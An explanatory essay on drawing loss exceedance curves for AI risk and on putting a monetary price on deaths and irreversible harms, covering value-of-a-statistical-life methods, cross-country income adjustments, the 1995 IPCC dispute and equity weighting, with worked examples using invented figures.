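# Putting Deaths and Irreversible Harms on a Monetary Loss Curve

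## What is a loss exceedance curve, and why are deaths hard to place on it?

A loss exceedance curve is a graph showing the probability that a year's losses will be at least as large as each given amount. The horizontal axis shows the amount of loss, nearly always in money, and the vertical axis shows the probability. Insurers draw these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and companies now draw them for cyberattacks. Some researchers want them for artificial intelligence too. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) work towards statements of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", each of which is one point on a curve.

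Cyber damage is measured in dollars, or nearly so. But people also worry that AI could help someone kill a great many people or cause irreversible harm, up to human extinction. These harms have no set dollar value, so putting them on the curve requires choosing one. Without that value, a catastrophe may look no worse on the curve than a large lawsuit.

### Four scenarios and a staircase

The numbers in the following example are invented. An AI developer faces four scenarios each year, which occur independently of one another.

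| Scenario | Yearly probability | Company's own costs | Compensation it pays | Company's total loss | Economic harm to others | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 20% | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Misuse that shuts hospitals' computers | 2% | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million | $2 billion | 30 |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 0.1% | $5 billion | $15 billion (all its remaining assets) | $20 billion | $500 billion | 100,000 |
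| Human extinction | 0.001% | $20 billion | none | $20 billion | no separate figure | 8 billion |

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe how to turn such a list into a curve. The analyst writes down what can happen, how likely it is and how much damage it does, sorts the rows by damage, and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. Plotted, the running totals make a staircase. Adding works for Kaplan and Garrick because they define their scenarios so that no two overlap. The developer's scenarios can overlap, since a breach and a hospital shutdown may fall in the same year. For independent events *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in an actuarial journal, has the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which multiplies the chances that each event does *not* happen and subtracts the result from one. (The article applies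 this product even to a table of hurricanes of which, by assumption, no more than one can strike in a year, where plain addition would be exact. The slip costs little: 8.7% in place of 9%.)

All four scenarios cost the company at least $10 million, so the probability of losing that much or more is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.99999, or about 21.7%. The breach costs less than $100 million, so the probability of losing $100 million or more is 2.1%. Only the last two scenarios cost at least $1 billion, and the probability of losing that much or more is 0.1%.

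The company's curve therefore starts at 21.7% and stays level until $50 million, where it falls to 2.1%. It falls again to 0.5% at $200 million and to 0.1% at $250 million, then stays level until it ends near $20 billion, when the company has nothing left to lose. The step at 0.5% reflects the 0.4% chance of a breach and a hospital shutdown in the same year, which together cost $250 million. The product formula would give only 0.1% there, because it follows the year's largest single loss. Catastrophe modellers use an *occurrence* curve for the year's largest loss and an *aggregate* curve, like this one, for the year's total. The two nearly coincide wherever a second event in the same year is very unlikely.

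### Simulated years, and how to read a point

Real models have thousands of possible events, each with a range of possible losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest insurance model for AI catastrophes, which adds up the losses from a random number of events, each with a random loss. Formulas for such totals quickly become unwieldy, so analysts simulate many years instead. For each year, the program draws which events occur and how large each loss is, then adds up the losses. The analyst ranks the years from worst to best. The probability of a year with a loss at least as large as a given year's is that year's rank divided by the number of years, as Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* illustrates with 10,000 simulated hurricane seasons. The 40th worst season has a probability of 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and a loss of about $154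 million in Verisk's made-up portfolio. Insurers also call this the 250-year loss, though two such years can occur in a row.

In 10,000 simulated years, the AI developer would have roughly 2,000 breaches, 200 hospital shutdowns and 10 mass-casualty events. About nine in ten such runs would include no extinction. ISACA's *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, an introduction to these curves for security managers, suggests simulating 100,000 years, but more than a third of runs that long would still include no extinction. Simulation is good at combining many moderately rare events, but at the far right of the curve it only returns the probability someone entered.

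The point at $100 million and 2.1% means that in about one year in 48 the company loses $100 million *or more*. The rest of the curve shows how much more, which here may be $20 billion. It also matters whether a curve covers a year or a single event. ISACA's example gives a 60% chance of losing over $20 million if a ransomware attack occurs. If such an attack succeeds once every ten years, the yearly chance is about 6%.

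Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary scale 20 centimetres wide and running to $20 billion, the $50 million breach would sit half a millimetre from the left edge, and a probability of 0.1% would be indistinguishable from zero. Kaplan and Garrick add that on logarithmic axes a typical curve bends downwards between two limits that are easy to see, the probability of any damage at all on the left and the greatest possible damage on the right. On ordinary axes, the area under the curve equals the average yearly loss, but readers can't judge that area by eye on logarithmic axes. For the developer, the average is about $34 million a year, of which $20 million comes from the mass-casualty scenario.

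### Why people want a single axis

When losses are measured in money, a board can compare the curve with its tolerance for loss and use it to set budgets, insurance and reserves. Freund (2024), in *From Measurement to Management*, gives the example of a company with revenue of $4.49 billion that is willing to lose about $5 million a year to cyber incidents. It buys insurance for losses between $5 million and $50 million. Its curve gives a probability of about 6.25% for losses beyond $50 million and puts the worst one percent of years at around $80 million, so the company knows how much capital to hold for losses that insurance does not cover.

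Losses in money can also be added together, and Rougier (2016), in *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, makes this the main argument for using money. Precautions cost money, so a monetary loss can be compared directly with the cost of preventing it. One precaution also often works against several hazards. If the developer screened its users more strictly, it might reduce the risk of both the hospital scenario and the mass-casualty scenario, and it would need a common unit to total the benefit. The losses have to be added within each simulated year. Adding the one-in-a-hundred losses from two hazards does not give the one-in-a-hundred loss from the pair, because their bad years need not coincide.

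For AI, comparing the curve with a risk tolerance is often still hypothetical. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which extra safeguards apply. These thresholds don't specify a probability or an amount of harm, so they can't be drawn as a tolerance line on the chart. A developer that adopted the curve would have to decide how likely a loss of a given size it would accept, as well as estimate how likely that loss is.

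### Why deaths do not arrive in money

The bill for replacing a broken server is a reasonable measure of the loss, but the bills that follow a death, such as funeral and legal costs, don't measure the loss of life. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a widely used standard for pricing cyber risk, sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and lost competitive advantage. All six are losses to the organisation, so if its failure kills someone, the death enters the total only through what the organisation then spends or forfeits. The standard permits measures other than money, but losses measured in another unit need a separate curve.

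Insurance estimates are filtered in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a scenario that the US government gave insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The insurers had to estimate property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation losses, and they could assume that the workers' compensation losses were limited to medical expenses. That assumption is reasonable for a firm estimating what it will have to pay, but the resulting total would not measure the full harm to Atlanta.

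Risk modellers who do care about the victims tend to choose a unit of harm to suit the danger. Murray and colleagues use dollars for cyberattacks and leave the unit for other domains to be settled domain by domain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines harm in a "domain-specific" unit and adds it up across the routes an attack might take. This works within cybercrime but not across domains, because dollars and deaths can't be added together. Two American AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A legislature can set both tests without converting deaths into dollars, but plotting both harms on one horizontal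 axis requires a common unit.

Records of past disasters also list deaths and costs separately. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* ranks American hurricanes once by deaths and once by cost. The Galveston hurricane of 1900 ranks first by deaths, with at least 8,000, and Hurricane Ike of 2008 ranks second by cost. The rankings differ partly because the costs are not adjusted for inflation, so a storm from 1900 could hardly rank high by cost. Adjusting them would still not show how far 8,000 deaths should move Galveston along the cost axis.

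Irreversible outcomes are also hard to place on the curve. Money measures damage well when someone can repair or replace what was lost. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, points out that even the area of flooded wetland is a doubtful measure of harm, since the habitat may recover quickly or slowly. The simulation also starts each year as if the last had left the world intact. Rougier admits that an earthquake cannot destroy a building twice unless someone rebuilds it in between, but defends the assumption of independent losses as a way to get a first model working. The assumption is meaningless for extinction, because there is no following year. An annual probability of 0.001% does equal "once in 100,000 years" arithmetically, but extinction can happen only once.

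Deaths can be converted to money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million. An F-N curve avoids this conversion by plotting the number of deaths (N) on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency (F) of N or more deaths on the vertical axis. Some charts put both deaths and dollars on the horizontal axis, including a well-known one for petrochemical tanks in Tokyo Bay that TU Delft reprints. Wherever a number of deaths lines up with a dollar amount, such a chart implies a price per death, even if its maker didn't intend one.

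Rougier writes that monetary loss is a measurable stand-in for harm, and that pricing a life may be distasteful. He therefore says a second stage should follow, in which people adjust the recommendation for any harm the monetary figure leaves out. He also suspects that very large losses do disproportionately large harm, which would make the stand-in least reliable at the right-hand end of the curve, where the deaths are.

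### The price of a death, and whose losses count

The developer's curve as drawn does not show deaths. Mass-casualty misuse and human extinction are both plotted at $20 billion, although the first kills 100,000 people and the second kills everyone. The thirty deaths caused by the hospitals' computer failure affect the curve only to the extent that the $150 million in compensation covers them.

Placing deaths on a loss exceedance curve requires deciding what price to put on a death and whose losses to count. A *company curve*, like the one above, counts only what the company itself loses, including the compensation it pays. A *societal curve* counts the full economic harm to everyone but leaves out compensation and other payments that only move money between parties. On the societal curve, the breach costs $130 million, the hospital shutdown $2.05 billion and the mass-casualty event $505 billion,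 before including any price for deaths. The probability of losing $1 billion or more rises from 0.1% on the company curve to 2.1% on the societal one.

Even on the societal curve, extinction remains a $20 billion loss, about one twenty-fifth of the loss from the mass-casualty event, until someone assigns a monetary value to the deaths. The two decisions also interact. At $14.2 million each, the thirty hospital deaths add $426 million to the loss on the societal curve, which is more than twice the company's entire loss in that scenario. They add to the loss on the company curve only what someone can make the company pay.

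## How is a death turned into a sum of money?

Governments usually price deaths with the VSL, which economists calculate by dividing what a person will pay for a reduction in risk by the size of the reduction:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the probability of death

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one *expected* death, which is the same figure as $142 divided by 1/100,000. That expected death is the "statistical life". Nobody knows in advance whose death it would be or whether it would happen at all. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that the hazard would have killed nobody that year.

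In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, HM Treasury calls the British version the "value of a prevented fatality" and warns that it is "not the value of a life". Someone who pays $142 to remove a tiny risk has not agreed to die for $14.2 million. The Treasury also says that the figure is not meant for emergencies or rescues. When miners are trapped underground, for example, the victims are known individuals, and rescuers don't stop digging because the cost has passed a few million pounds per person. The VSL describes a choice made beforehand by living people who each carry a little of the risk, so it is different from compensation, which goes to survivors after a death. The Treasury uses the figure because an appraisal without it would in effect treat human safety as worth nothing.

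### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

An older method valued a death at the wages the victim would probably have earned, giving less weight to those in the distant future. Wage tables make this easy to calculate, but the method assigns no monetary loss to the death of a retired person. If the analyst also subtracts what the victim would have consumed, a retired person's death counts as a gain.

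Viscusi and Aldy's *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003) reviews more than 60 studies from ten countries. It traces the modern approach to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed the economics of saving lives in 1968. Since then, economists have asked what the people at risk would pay to be safer, instead of what the economy loses when one of them dies. On this view, the benefit of a safety measure is the lower probability of death for everyone affected, including the great majority who would have survived anyway.

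Some official figures still include lost earnings as one component. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, estimates the cost of a death at work at £2,419,420 (Little and MacLennan, 2026, *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*). Productivity losses and employers' costs make up £483,160 of that, and public spending, such as healthcare and administration, another £157,208. The remaining £1,779,052 is the human cost. Counting only productivity losses and employers' costs would therefore leave out four-fifths of the total.

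### Wages for dangerous work

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that wages vary with the hardship of the job. If two jobs differ only in how likely they are to kill the worker, the more dangerous one should pay more, and the difference shows what workers accept in exchange for the risk. Viscusi and Aldy set this out with a worker who earns a wage *w* and faces a probability *p* of an accident. The worker's wellbeing is U(w) if nothing happens and V(w) if the accident does. To keep the worker equally content as the risk rises, the wage must rise at the rate

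dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] ÷ [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The top of the fraction is how much worse off the accident makes the worker. The bottom is how much an extra dollar is worth to the worker, averaged over the two outcomes. People therefore want more money to accept a risk when they have more to lose and when an extra dollar means less to them, which is one reason the VSL rises with income.

Nobody observes U or V, so economists estimate the rate from large samples of workers with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors on one outcome. In simplified form it is

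wage = constant + effect of personal traits + effect of job traits + γ₁ × fatal risk + γ₂ × injury risk + error

The personal traits include education, experience and age, and the job traits include industry and physical effort. Many versions also account for the insurance payments an injured worker would receive. The VSL is calculated from γ₁, the extra pay for each unit of fatal risk. If γ₁ were four cents an hour for each additional yearly death per 100,000 workers, someone working 2,000 hours a year would earn $80 more for bearing that risk. Together, 100,000 such workers would earn an extra $8 million for one expected death, which is the VSL.

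The regression includes a long list of traits because safe jobs tend to be the best paid in the raw data, since people who can earn more give up some of that pay for safety. Any skill the regression doesn't measure can therefore hide part of the premium for danger.

Researchers also have to know how dangerous each job is, and early studies had poor data on this. Several relied on Society of Actuaries figures for 37 occupations in which about one worker in 1,000 died each year, nearly ten times the rate in other data. People who take such jobs probably mind danger less than most, so their VSL estimates came out low. The figures also included deaths unrelated to work, which placed actors among the workers most at risk. Later sources were better but still disagreed. For 1992 to 1995, one American agency counted 3.5 deaths per 100,000 workers in wholesale trade and another counted 5.4. If the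 true risks are 50% higher than the measured ones, the same wage premium yields a VSL one third lower.

Even with perfect death counts, a wage can reflect a risk only if workers know about it. Few of the studies asked workers how dangerous they thought their jobs were, and Viscusi and Aldy found no research on what employers believed. The U.S. wage studies they reviewed typically gave a value of a statistical life (VSL) between $4 million and $9 million. Studies of what people pay for safer cars, fire alarms and houses gave similar results.

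### Asking people what they would pay

Wage studies cover only people with jobs, and mostly only accidents at work, but researchers can survey anyone about any hazard. In contingent valuation, they ask directly how much a person would pay for a given reduction in risk. In choice experiments, they offer a series of options that differ in price and safety and infer the trade-off from the respondent's choices.

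Few people have a feel for the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one of 3 in 100,000, and many offer about the same sum to remove either. Economists call this scope insensitivity. If the sum is $142, the smaller risk implies a VSL of $14.2 million and the larger one implies $4.7 million, so the result depends on which risk the researcher asked about.

One remedy is to break the question into two easier ones. Someone might be willing to pay £2,000 to avoid a particular injury, and might also accept a treatment for that injury with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing them. Together, these answers imply that avoiding a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is worth £2,000 to them, which gives a VSL of £2 million. If they accepted a 1-in-500 chance instead, the VSL would be £1 million. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, recommend this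 "chained" method for new British research, but they acknowledge that combining two imprecise answers can compound the imprecision and produce extreme outliers. The current British values come from a very small survey in the 1990s, and using them today assumes that attitudes to safety have barely changed since.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. A survey can ask for willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to remove a risk, or for willingness to accept, the least they would take to bear it. For a very small risk the two should be nearly equal, and in the theory behind the wage studies they are. In surveys they differ, and TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* proposes studying drivers' route choices as a way to close the gap.

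### How far the estimates spread

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, reviewed 277 studies containing more than 4,000 estimates. The OECD's *Mortality Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) covers both surveys and evidence from behaviour. Its averages, worked out in the chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, rest on the 156 studies published since 2009:

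| Where the studies took place | Average VSL (2022 dollars) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $7.2 million | $5.4–8.9 million |
| European Union | $7.6 million | $6.4–8.9 million |
| All OECD countries | $7.1 million | $5.4–8.8 million |
| Low- and middle-income countries | $0.9 million | $0.3–1.5 million |

The intervals show the uncertainty about each *average*. Estimates from single studies vary more, and they can change greatly over time. When researchers repeated a survey in China after 11 years, the VSL was 25 times as high. Economic growth could explain that rise only if the VSL grew far faster than incomes. The OECD removed 47 extreme estimates before averaging, but including them would raise the overall mean by only about 5%.

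Surveys and evidence from behaviour have very different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they give broadly similar averages. But both averages may be too high, because researchers and journals may prefer large, positive values and leave small or negative ones unpublished. One analysis that the OECD cites found that correcting for this would lower the average from wage studies by 70–80%, and another found a reduction of 90% for surveys. Cuts of that size would reduce a VSL of $14.2 million to between $1.4 million and $4.3 million.

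The OECD made no such correction. It points out that the statistical tests rest on doubtful assumptions, and that many surveys rule out negative answers by design, which can look like selective publication. It also says that no official guidance it knows of corrects for the bias, which helps explain its decision but does less to support the number. Until the question of bias is settled, the narrow intervals in the table overstate how much is known.

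Changes in method also change the figures. In 2012 the OECD recommended $3 million for its member countries, which comes to $4.6 million after adjusting for inflation and income growth up to 2022. In the chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, the OECD now recommends $7.1 million, over 50% more than the adjusted figure. It says the likely reasons include an entirely new set of studies, the inclusion of evidence from behaviour, and a switch from the median to the mean.

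### Figures now in force

The US Department of Transportation has raised its VSL from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013, so the 56% rise reflects only higher prices and real incomes. Its figure is high even for the United States. The department used $12.5 million for 2022, while the OECD recommends $8.5 million for the country in 2022 dollars.

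The British figure of £2.42 million for a death at work is about $3.1 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound, less than a quarter of the American figure. Americans are richer on average, but that explains only part of the gap. The American figure comes from wage studies, while the British one goes back to that small survey. The OECD recommends $8.4 million for the European Union, where average incomes are also well below American ones. Respectable figures for the price of a death therefore differ by a factor of four or five, even before an analyst considers whether the price should depend on the victim's country, income or age.

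### Injuries, years of life and court awards

Catastrophes injure more people than they kill, and the VSL can also be used to value injuries. American transport officials grade injuries on a six-step medical scale and value each grade as a fraction of a VSL. A minor injury counts as 0.003, a moderate one as 0.047, a serious one as 0.105, a severe one as 0.266, a critical one as 0.593 and an unsurvivable one as 1. With a VSL of $14.2 million, a minor injury costs $42,600 and a serious one about $1.5 million. If the hospital shutdown in the developer's example also left 200 patients with serious injuries, those injuries would add $298 million to the loss, which is 70% of the amount for the thirty deaths.

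British practice prices workplace injuries directly. Little and MacLennan give an average of £13,301 for a non-fatal injury, so about 182 injuries have the same monetary value as one death. They use these prices to evaluate a £10,000 grant for a safer way of transferring pilots between ships at sea. The grant would pay for itself if it prevented 0.004 deaths or 0.75 injuries.

Another approach is to price each year of life lost. The Treasury recommends it where a policy changes life expectancy, as cleaner air does. A single price per year and a single price per death can't both hold for people of different ages, so better surveys would not remove the conflict between them. British guidance cited by Chilton and colleagues valued a prevented fatality at £1.6 million and a year of life at £60,000. Ignoring any discount for later years, the two agree only for someone with about 27 years left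 to live. Pricing by the year gives £600,000 for someone with ten years left and £3.6 million for someone with sixty.

Health economists also adjust each year of life for its quality. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in perfect health, so two people who each gain a year at half of full health gain one QALY between them (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025, *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options*). The price of a QALY varies even within one government. The British health department used £70,000 (in 2020/21 prices) to appraise a higher legal age for buying tobacco, while NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. A death that takes away forty years of perfect health is therefore valued at £2.8 million at the first price and £0.8 million to £1.2 million at NICE's.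 NICE has to work within a limited budget, so its price need not match what people would pay for their own health. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* describes a way to derive the prices of a death, a life-year and a QALY used in appraisal from the same people's preferences, so that any remaining differences would not come from surveying different people.

Courts value a death by the losses of the people left behind. In England and Wales, dependants can claim lost financial support and funeral costs, and some close relatives also receive a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Many American states allow more for the loss of companionship. An award may be small if the victim supported nobody, however much that person would have paid to stay alive. Court awards are therefore a poor measure of the harm itself, though they are the right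 figure for estimating what a company will have to pay.

### The developer's curve with deaths included

The methods give very different totals for the 30-death and 100,000-death scenarios in the developer's example. The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.30 per pound and leaves each figure in its original year's prices.

| Price per death | In dollars | 30 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
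| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $426 million | $1.42 trillion |
| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million | $255 million | $850 billion |
| Forty QALYs at £70,000 | $3.6 million | $109 million | $364 billion |
| British cost of a death at work | $3.1 million | $94 million | $315 billion |
| OECD, for the world | $2.7 million | $81 million | $270 billion |
| British productivity and employers' costs alone | $0.6 million | $19 million | $63 billion |

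Multiplying in this way assumes that a price measured on tiny risks still holds when 100,000 people die at once. On that assumption, the American figure raises the loss on the societal curve from $2.05 billion to about $2.48 billion for the hospital shutdown, and from $505 billion to $1.925 trillion for the mass-casualty event. The probabilities don't change, so both points move straight to the right.

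With the British figure, the mass-casualty event comes to about $820 billion. The price per death is lower than the American one by a factor of 4.5, but the total is lower by a factor of only 2.3, because the $505 billion of other harm does not change. On a logarithmic chart with three centimetres to each tenfold step, the British point is 1.1 centimetres to the left of the American point. Switching figures moves the hospital shutdown by less than two millimetres. Leaving out the deaths would put the mass-casualty event 1.7 centimetres to the left of the American point. A tenfold error in its probability, which is easy to make for an event nobody has seen, would move it three centimetres up or down.

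Even a small gap between the curves can change a decision. The mass-casualty scenario adds an average of $1.9 billion a year to society's losses at the American price and about $820 million at the British price. A safeguard that removed the scenario for $1 billion a year would therefore be worth buying at the American price but not at the British one. A regulator who refused to accept even a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion would reject the developer's curve at the American price. At the British price, the scenario's loss is below $1 trillion, so the curve would pass as long as extinction stayed at its placeholder of $20 billion.

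## Should every death carry the same price?

The American and British prices come from rich countries, but the 100,000 victims of mass-casualty misuse could live anywhere. Because the VSL rises with income, anyone drawing a curve for worldwide harm must either give every death the same price or vary the price with the victims' incomes.

### Transferring a price between countries

Many countries have few good VSL studies of their own, or none. Analysts then take a figure from elsewhere and adjust it for income:

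VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^elasticity

The income elasticity is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, people who earn a tenth as much have a tenth of the VSL. With an elasticity of 0.5 they have about a third of it, and with 1.5 about a thirtieth.

Suppose the victims of the developer's mass-casualty scenario earn a tenth of the average American income. Starting from the American figure of $14.2 million, the formula gives these results:

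| Income elasticity | Price per death | 100,000 deaths | Total loss on the societal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same price for everyone) | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion | $1.925 trillion |
| 0.5 | $4.5 million | $449 billion | $954 billion |
| 1.0 | $1.42 million | $142 billion | $647 billion |
| 1.5 | $0.45 million | $45 billion | $550 billion |

The scenario has a yearly probability of 0.1%, so a safeguard that removed it for $1 billion a year would be worth buying only in the first row.

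Estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) have risen. Viscusi and Aldy put it at 0.5 to 0.6 in 2003. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of its 2025 review, uses 3,870 estimates from 49 countries and finds an elasticity of about 1.0 to 1.1 in most of its main models. The results range from 1.16 to 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries alone, and from −0.6 to 1.5 for rich countries, where most are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

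The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries and 1.5 as a check for poorer ones. An elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of about $240,000 for Tanzania and $19.2 million for Luxembourg, so one death in Luxembourg has the same price as 80 in Tanzania. The higher elasticity reduces Tanzania's VSL to $127,000, and the lower one reduces Luxembourg's to $12.1 million. The OECD warns that the method is least certain for very poor and very rich countries. The method also produces a jump in the middle of the income range. A country with a GDP of $13,485 per person gets a VSL of $1.7 million if the analyst classes it as high-income and $1.1 million if not.

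The starting figure matters as well. When unreliable data rule out a local estimate, *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* argues for always starting from the U.S. VSL of $9.6 million. The OECD prefers to start from the average for the smallest group of countries that includes the country in question.

### The dispute over the IPCC's 1995 assessment

In 1995 governments fought over prices of this kind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was preparing its second major assessment, and one chapter estimated the monetary cost of the damage from global warming. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The chapter's lead author was the economist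 David Pearce.

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary for policymakers. They wanted the same value for every human life, preferably the higher one.

The price of a death could have decided what the chapter implied for policy. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. On those figures, prevention wasn't worth its cost. In its own submission, the institute rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to income, and added that developing countries had no responsibility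 for causing the problem.

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He told Times Higher Education that the chapter "simply says that people value risks differently", partly because their incomes differ. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked his team for one and that an average would barely change the overall conclusions. He also said that valuing every life at the rich countries' level had no scientific basis, and denied that the chapter was an argument for doing nothing.

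An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose warming kills 10 people in a rich country, valued at $1.5 million each, and 90 in a poor one, valued at $100,000 each. The total is $24 million, or an average of $240,000 per death. Pricing every death at that average leaves the total unchanged but raises the poor country's share of it from 38% to 90%. Pricing every death at $1.5 million raises the total to $150 million. David Pearce was therefore right that using an average need not change the total, and the objectors were right that using the rich countries' price would change it a great deal. The chapter's estimates of damage and cost were close enough for that change to reverse which was larger.

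The chapter stayed in the assessment, and the governments got their changes in the summary. The IPCC's approved *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It also includes both results from the example, that a global average could leave total damage unchanged and that the rich countries' value would multiply it several times.

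In the IPCC's next assessment, in 2001, *The Use of Average Damages* observed that many analysts find it unacceptable to use different values for different countries in a policy that the whole international community decides, and that they apply one average VSL, about €1 million, to every country. The IPCC (2007) later cited this approach as a recommendation meant to treat all human beings as equal. According to the OECD, however, economists who model climate damage still usually vary the VSL with each country's income.

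Meyer also complained that the chapter's prices were based on poor countries staying poor, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts were based on their growing richer. Analysts have found this complaint easier to accept. The OECD now advises raising the VSL in step with income per person, so 2% annual growth raises it by 2% a year. A curve for harms some years away needs the same adjustment.

### Equity weights

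The economists' considered reply was to keep the income-based prices and correct for inequality when adding them up. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, proposed multiplying each person's loss by an equity weight, which is larger for poorer people because a dollar matters more to them. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, write the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption *C* as C^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε). The value of one more dollar is then C^(−ε), and the weight on person *i*'s loss, measured in the dollars of a reference person *x*, is

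weight = (consumption of *x* ÷ consumption of *i*)^ε

The number ε sets how quickly extra money loses value as people grow richer. If ε is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If ε is 1, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the reference person's consumption counts as ten dollars.

Combining this weight with the transfer formula, and treating consumption as proportional to income, gives

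weighted price in B = VSL in A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^(elasticity − ε)

when the reference person lives in country A. If the elasticity and ε are both 1, the exponent is zero and the two adjustments cancel. Victims with a tenth of the American income then have a price of $1.42 million times ten, which is the American $14.2 million again. A single price for all deaths is thus a special case of equity weighting, as the IPCC noted in 2001. If the elasticity is 1.5 and ε stays at 1, the weighted price is only $4.5 million. Fankhauser and colleagues likewise found that a uniform price fits many reasonable accounts of welfare but not all of them.

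The choice of reference person greatly affects the figures. Anthoff and colleagues found that their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the region they used as the reference. But changing the reference person does not change which policies are worth adopting, provided the analyst weights the costs the same way. Suppose the average person in the world earns a fifth of the American income. If that person is the reference and the elasticity and ε are both 1, each death is priced at $2.84 million and the 100,000 deaths come to $284 billion. A dollar spent by Americans counts as 20 cents, so a safeguard that costs them $1 billion counts as $200 million. The deaths avoided each year are worth 1.42 times the cost of the safeguard, the same ratio as when the analyst measures everything in American dollars.

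An analyst can easily go wrong by doing only half of this, because the OECD's global average of $2.7 million looks like a neutral price for deaths anywhere. Comparing it with an American company's costs in ordinary dollars converts the deaths into an average person's money but leaves the cost of the safeguard in a rich person's money. The 100,000 deaths then justify spending $270 million a year instead of $1.42 billion. Anthoff and colleagues recommend using the region making the decision as the reference, which means that region values other people's losses as if they were its own.

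Applied consistently, equity weights would also raise the value of property damage. If the $500 billion of economic harm to others in the mass-casualty scenario fell entirely on people with a tenth of the American income, it would count as $5 trillion with an ε of 1. Official appraisals seldom weight property damage this way. The OECD uses no equity weights because economists disagree about their rationale and how to apply them. Anyone who makes a curve that prices deaths equally but leaves property at market value should label it a compromise.

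### Who pays for the safety

Income-based prices make most sense when the people at risk also pay for the protection. At a VSL of $240,000, each of 100,000 Tanzanians would pay $2.40 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If their government taxed them $20 each to do so, they would be worse off by their own judgment, since they have more urgent uses for the money. An appraisal using the American VSL would justify a tax of up to $142 each. Using the lower figure here respects how people want to spend their own limited money and does not rank their lives below American ones.

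That argument fails when a foreign company creates the risk. If an American AI developer pays for the safeguard, the Tanzanians give up nothing to get it, and the $2.40 reflects only how little they have. Since the developer is exposing them to a danger, it would be more natural to ask how much money they would accept to bear it (their willingness to accept). The IPCC noted in 1995 that analysts had not yet widely applied that measure to climate damage. Using it would not make the prices equal, though, because a poor person would probably accept less than a rich one.

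The better reason for equal prices is that income-based prices give the developer a discount for endangering poor people. If American deaths were priced at the American figure and Tanzanian deaths at the OECD's, each death from the same misuse would add about 59 times as much to the loss in the United States as in Tanzania. A developer could then improve its curve by testing risky products in Tanzania first. Governments don't usually allow such discounts at home. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has acknowledged that other American agencies apply one VSL to everyone a regulation protects.

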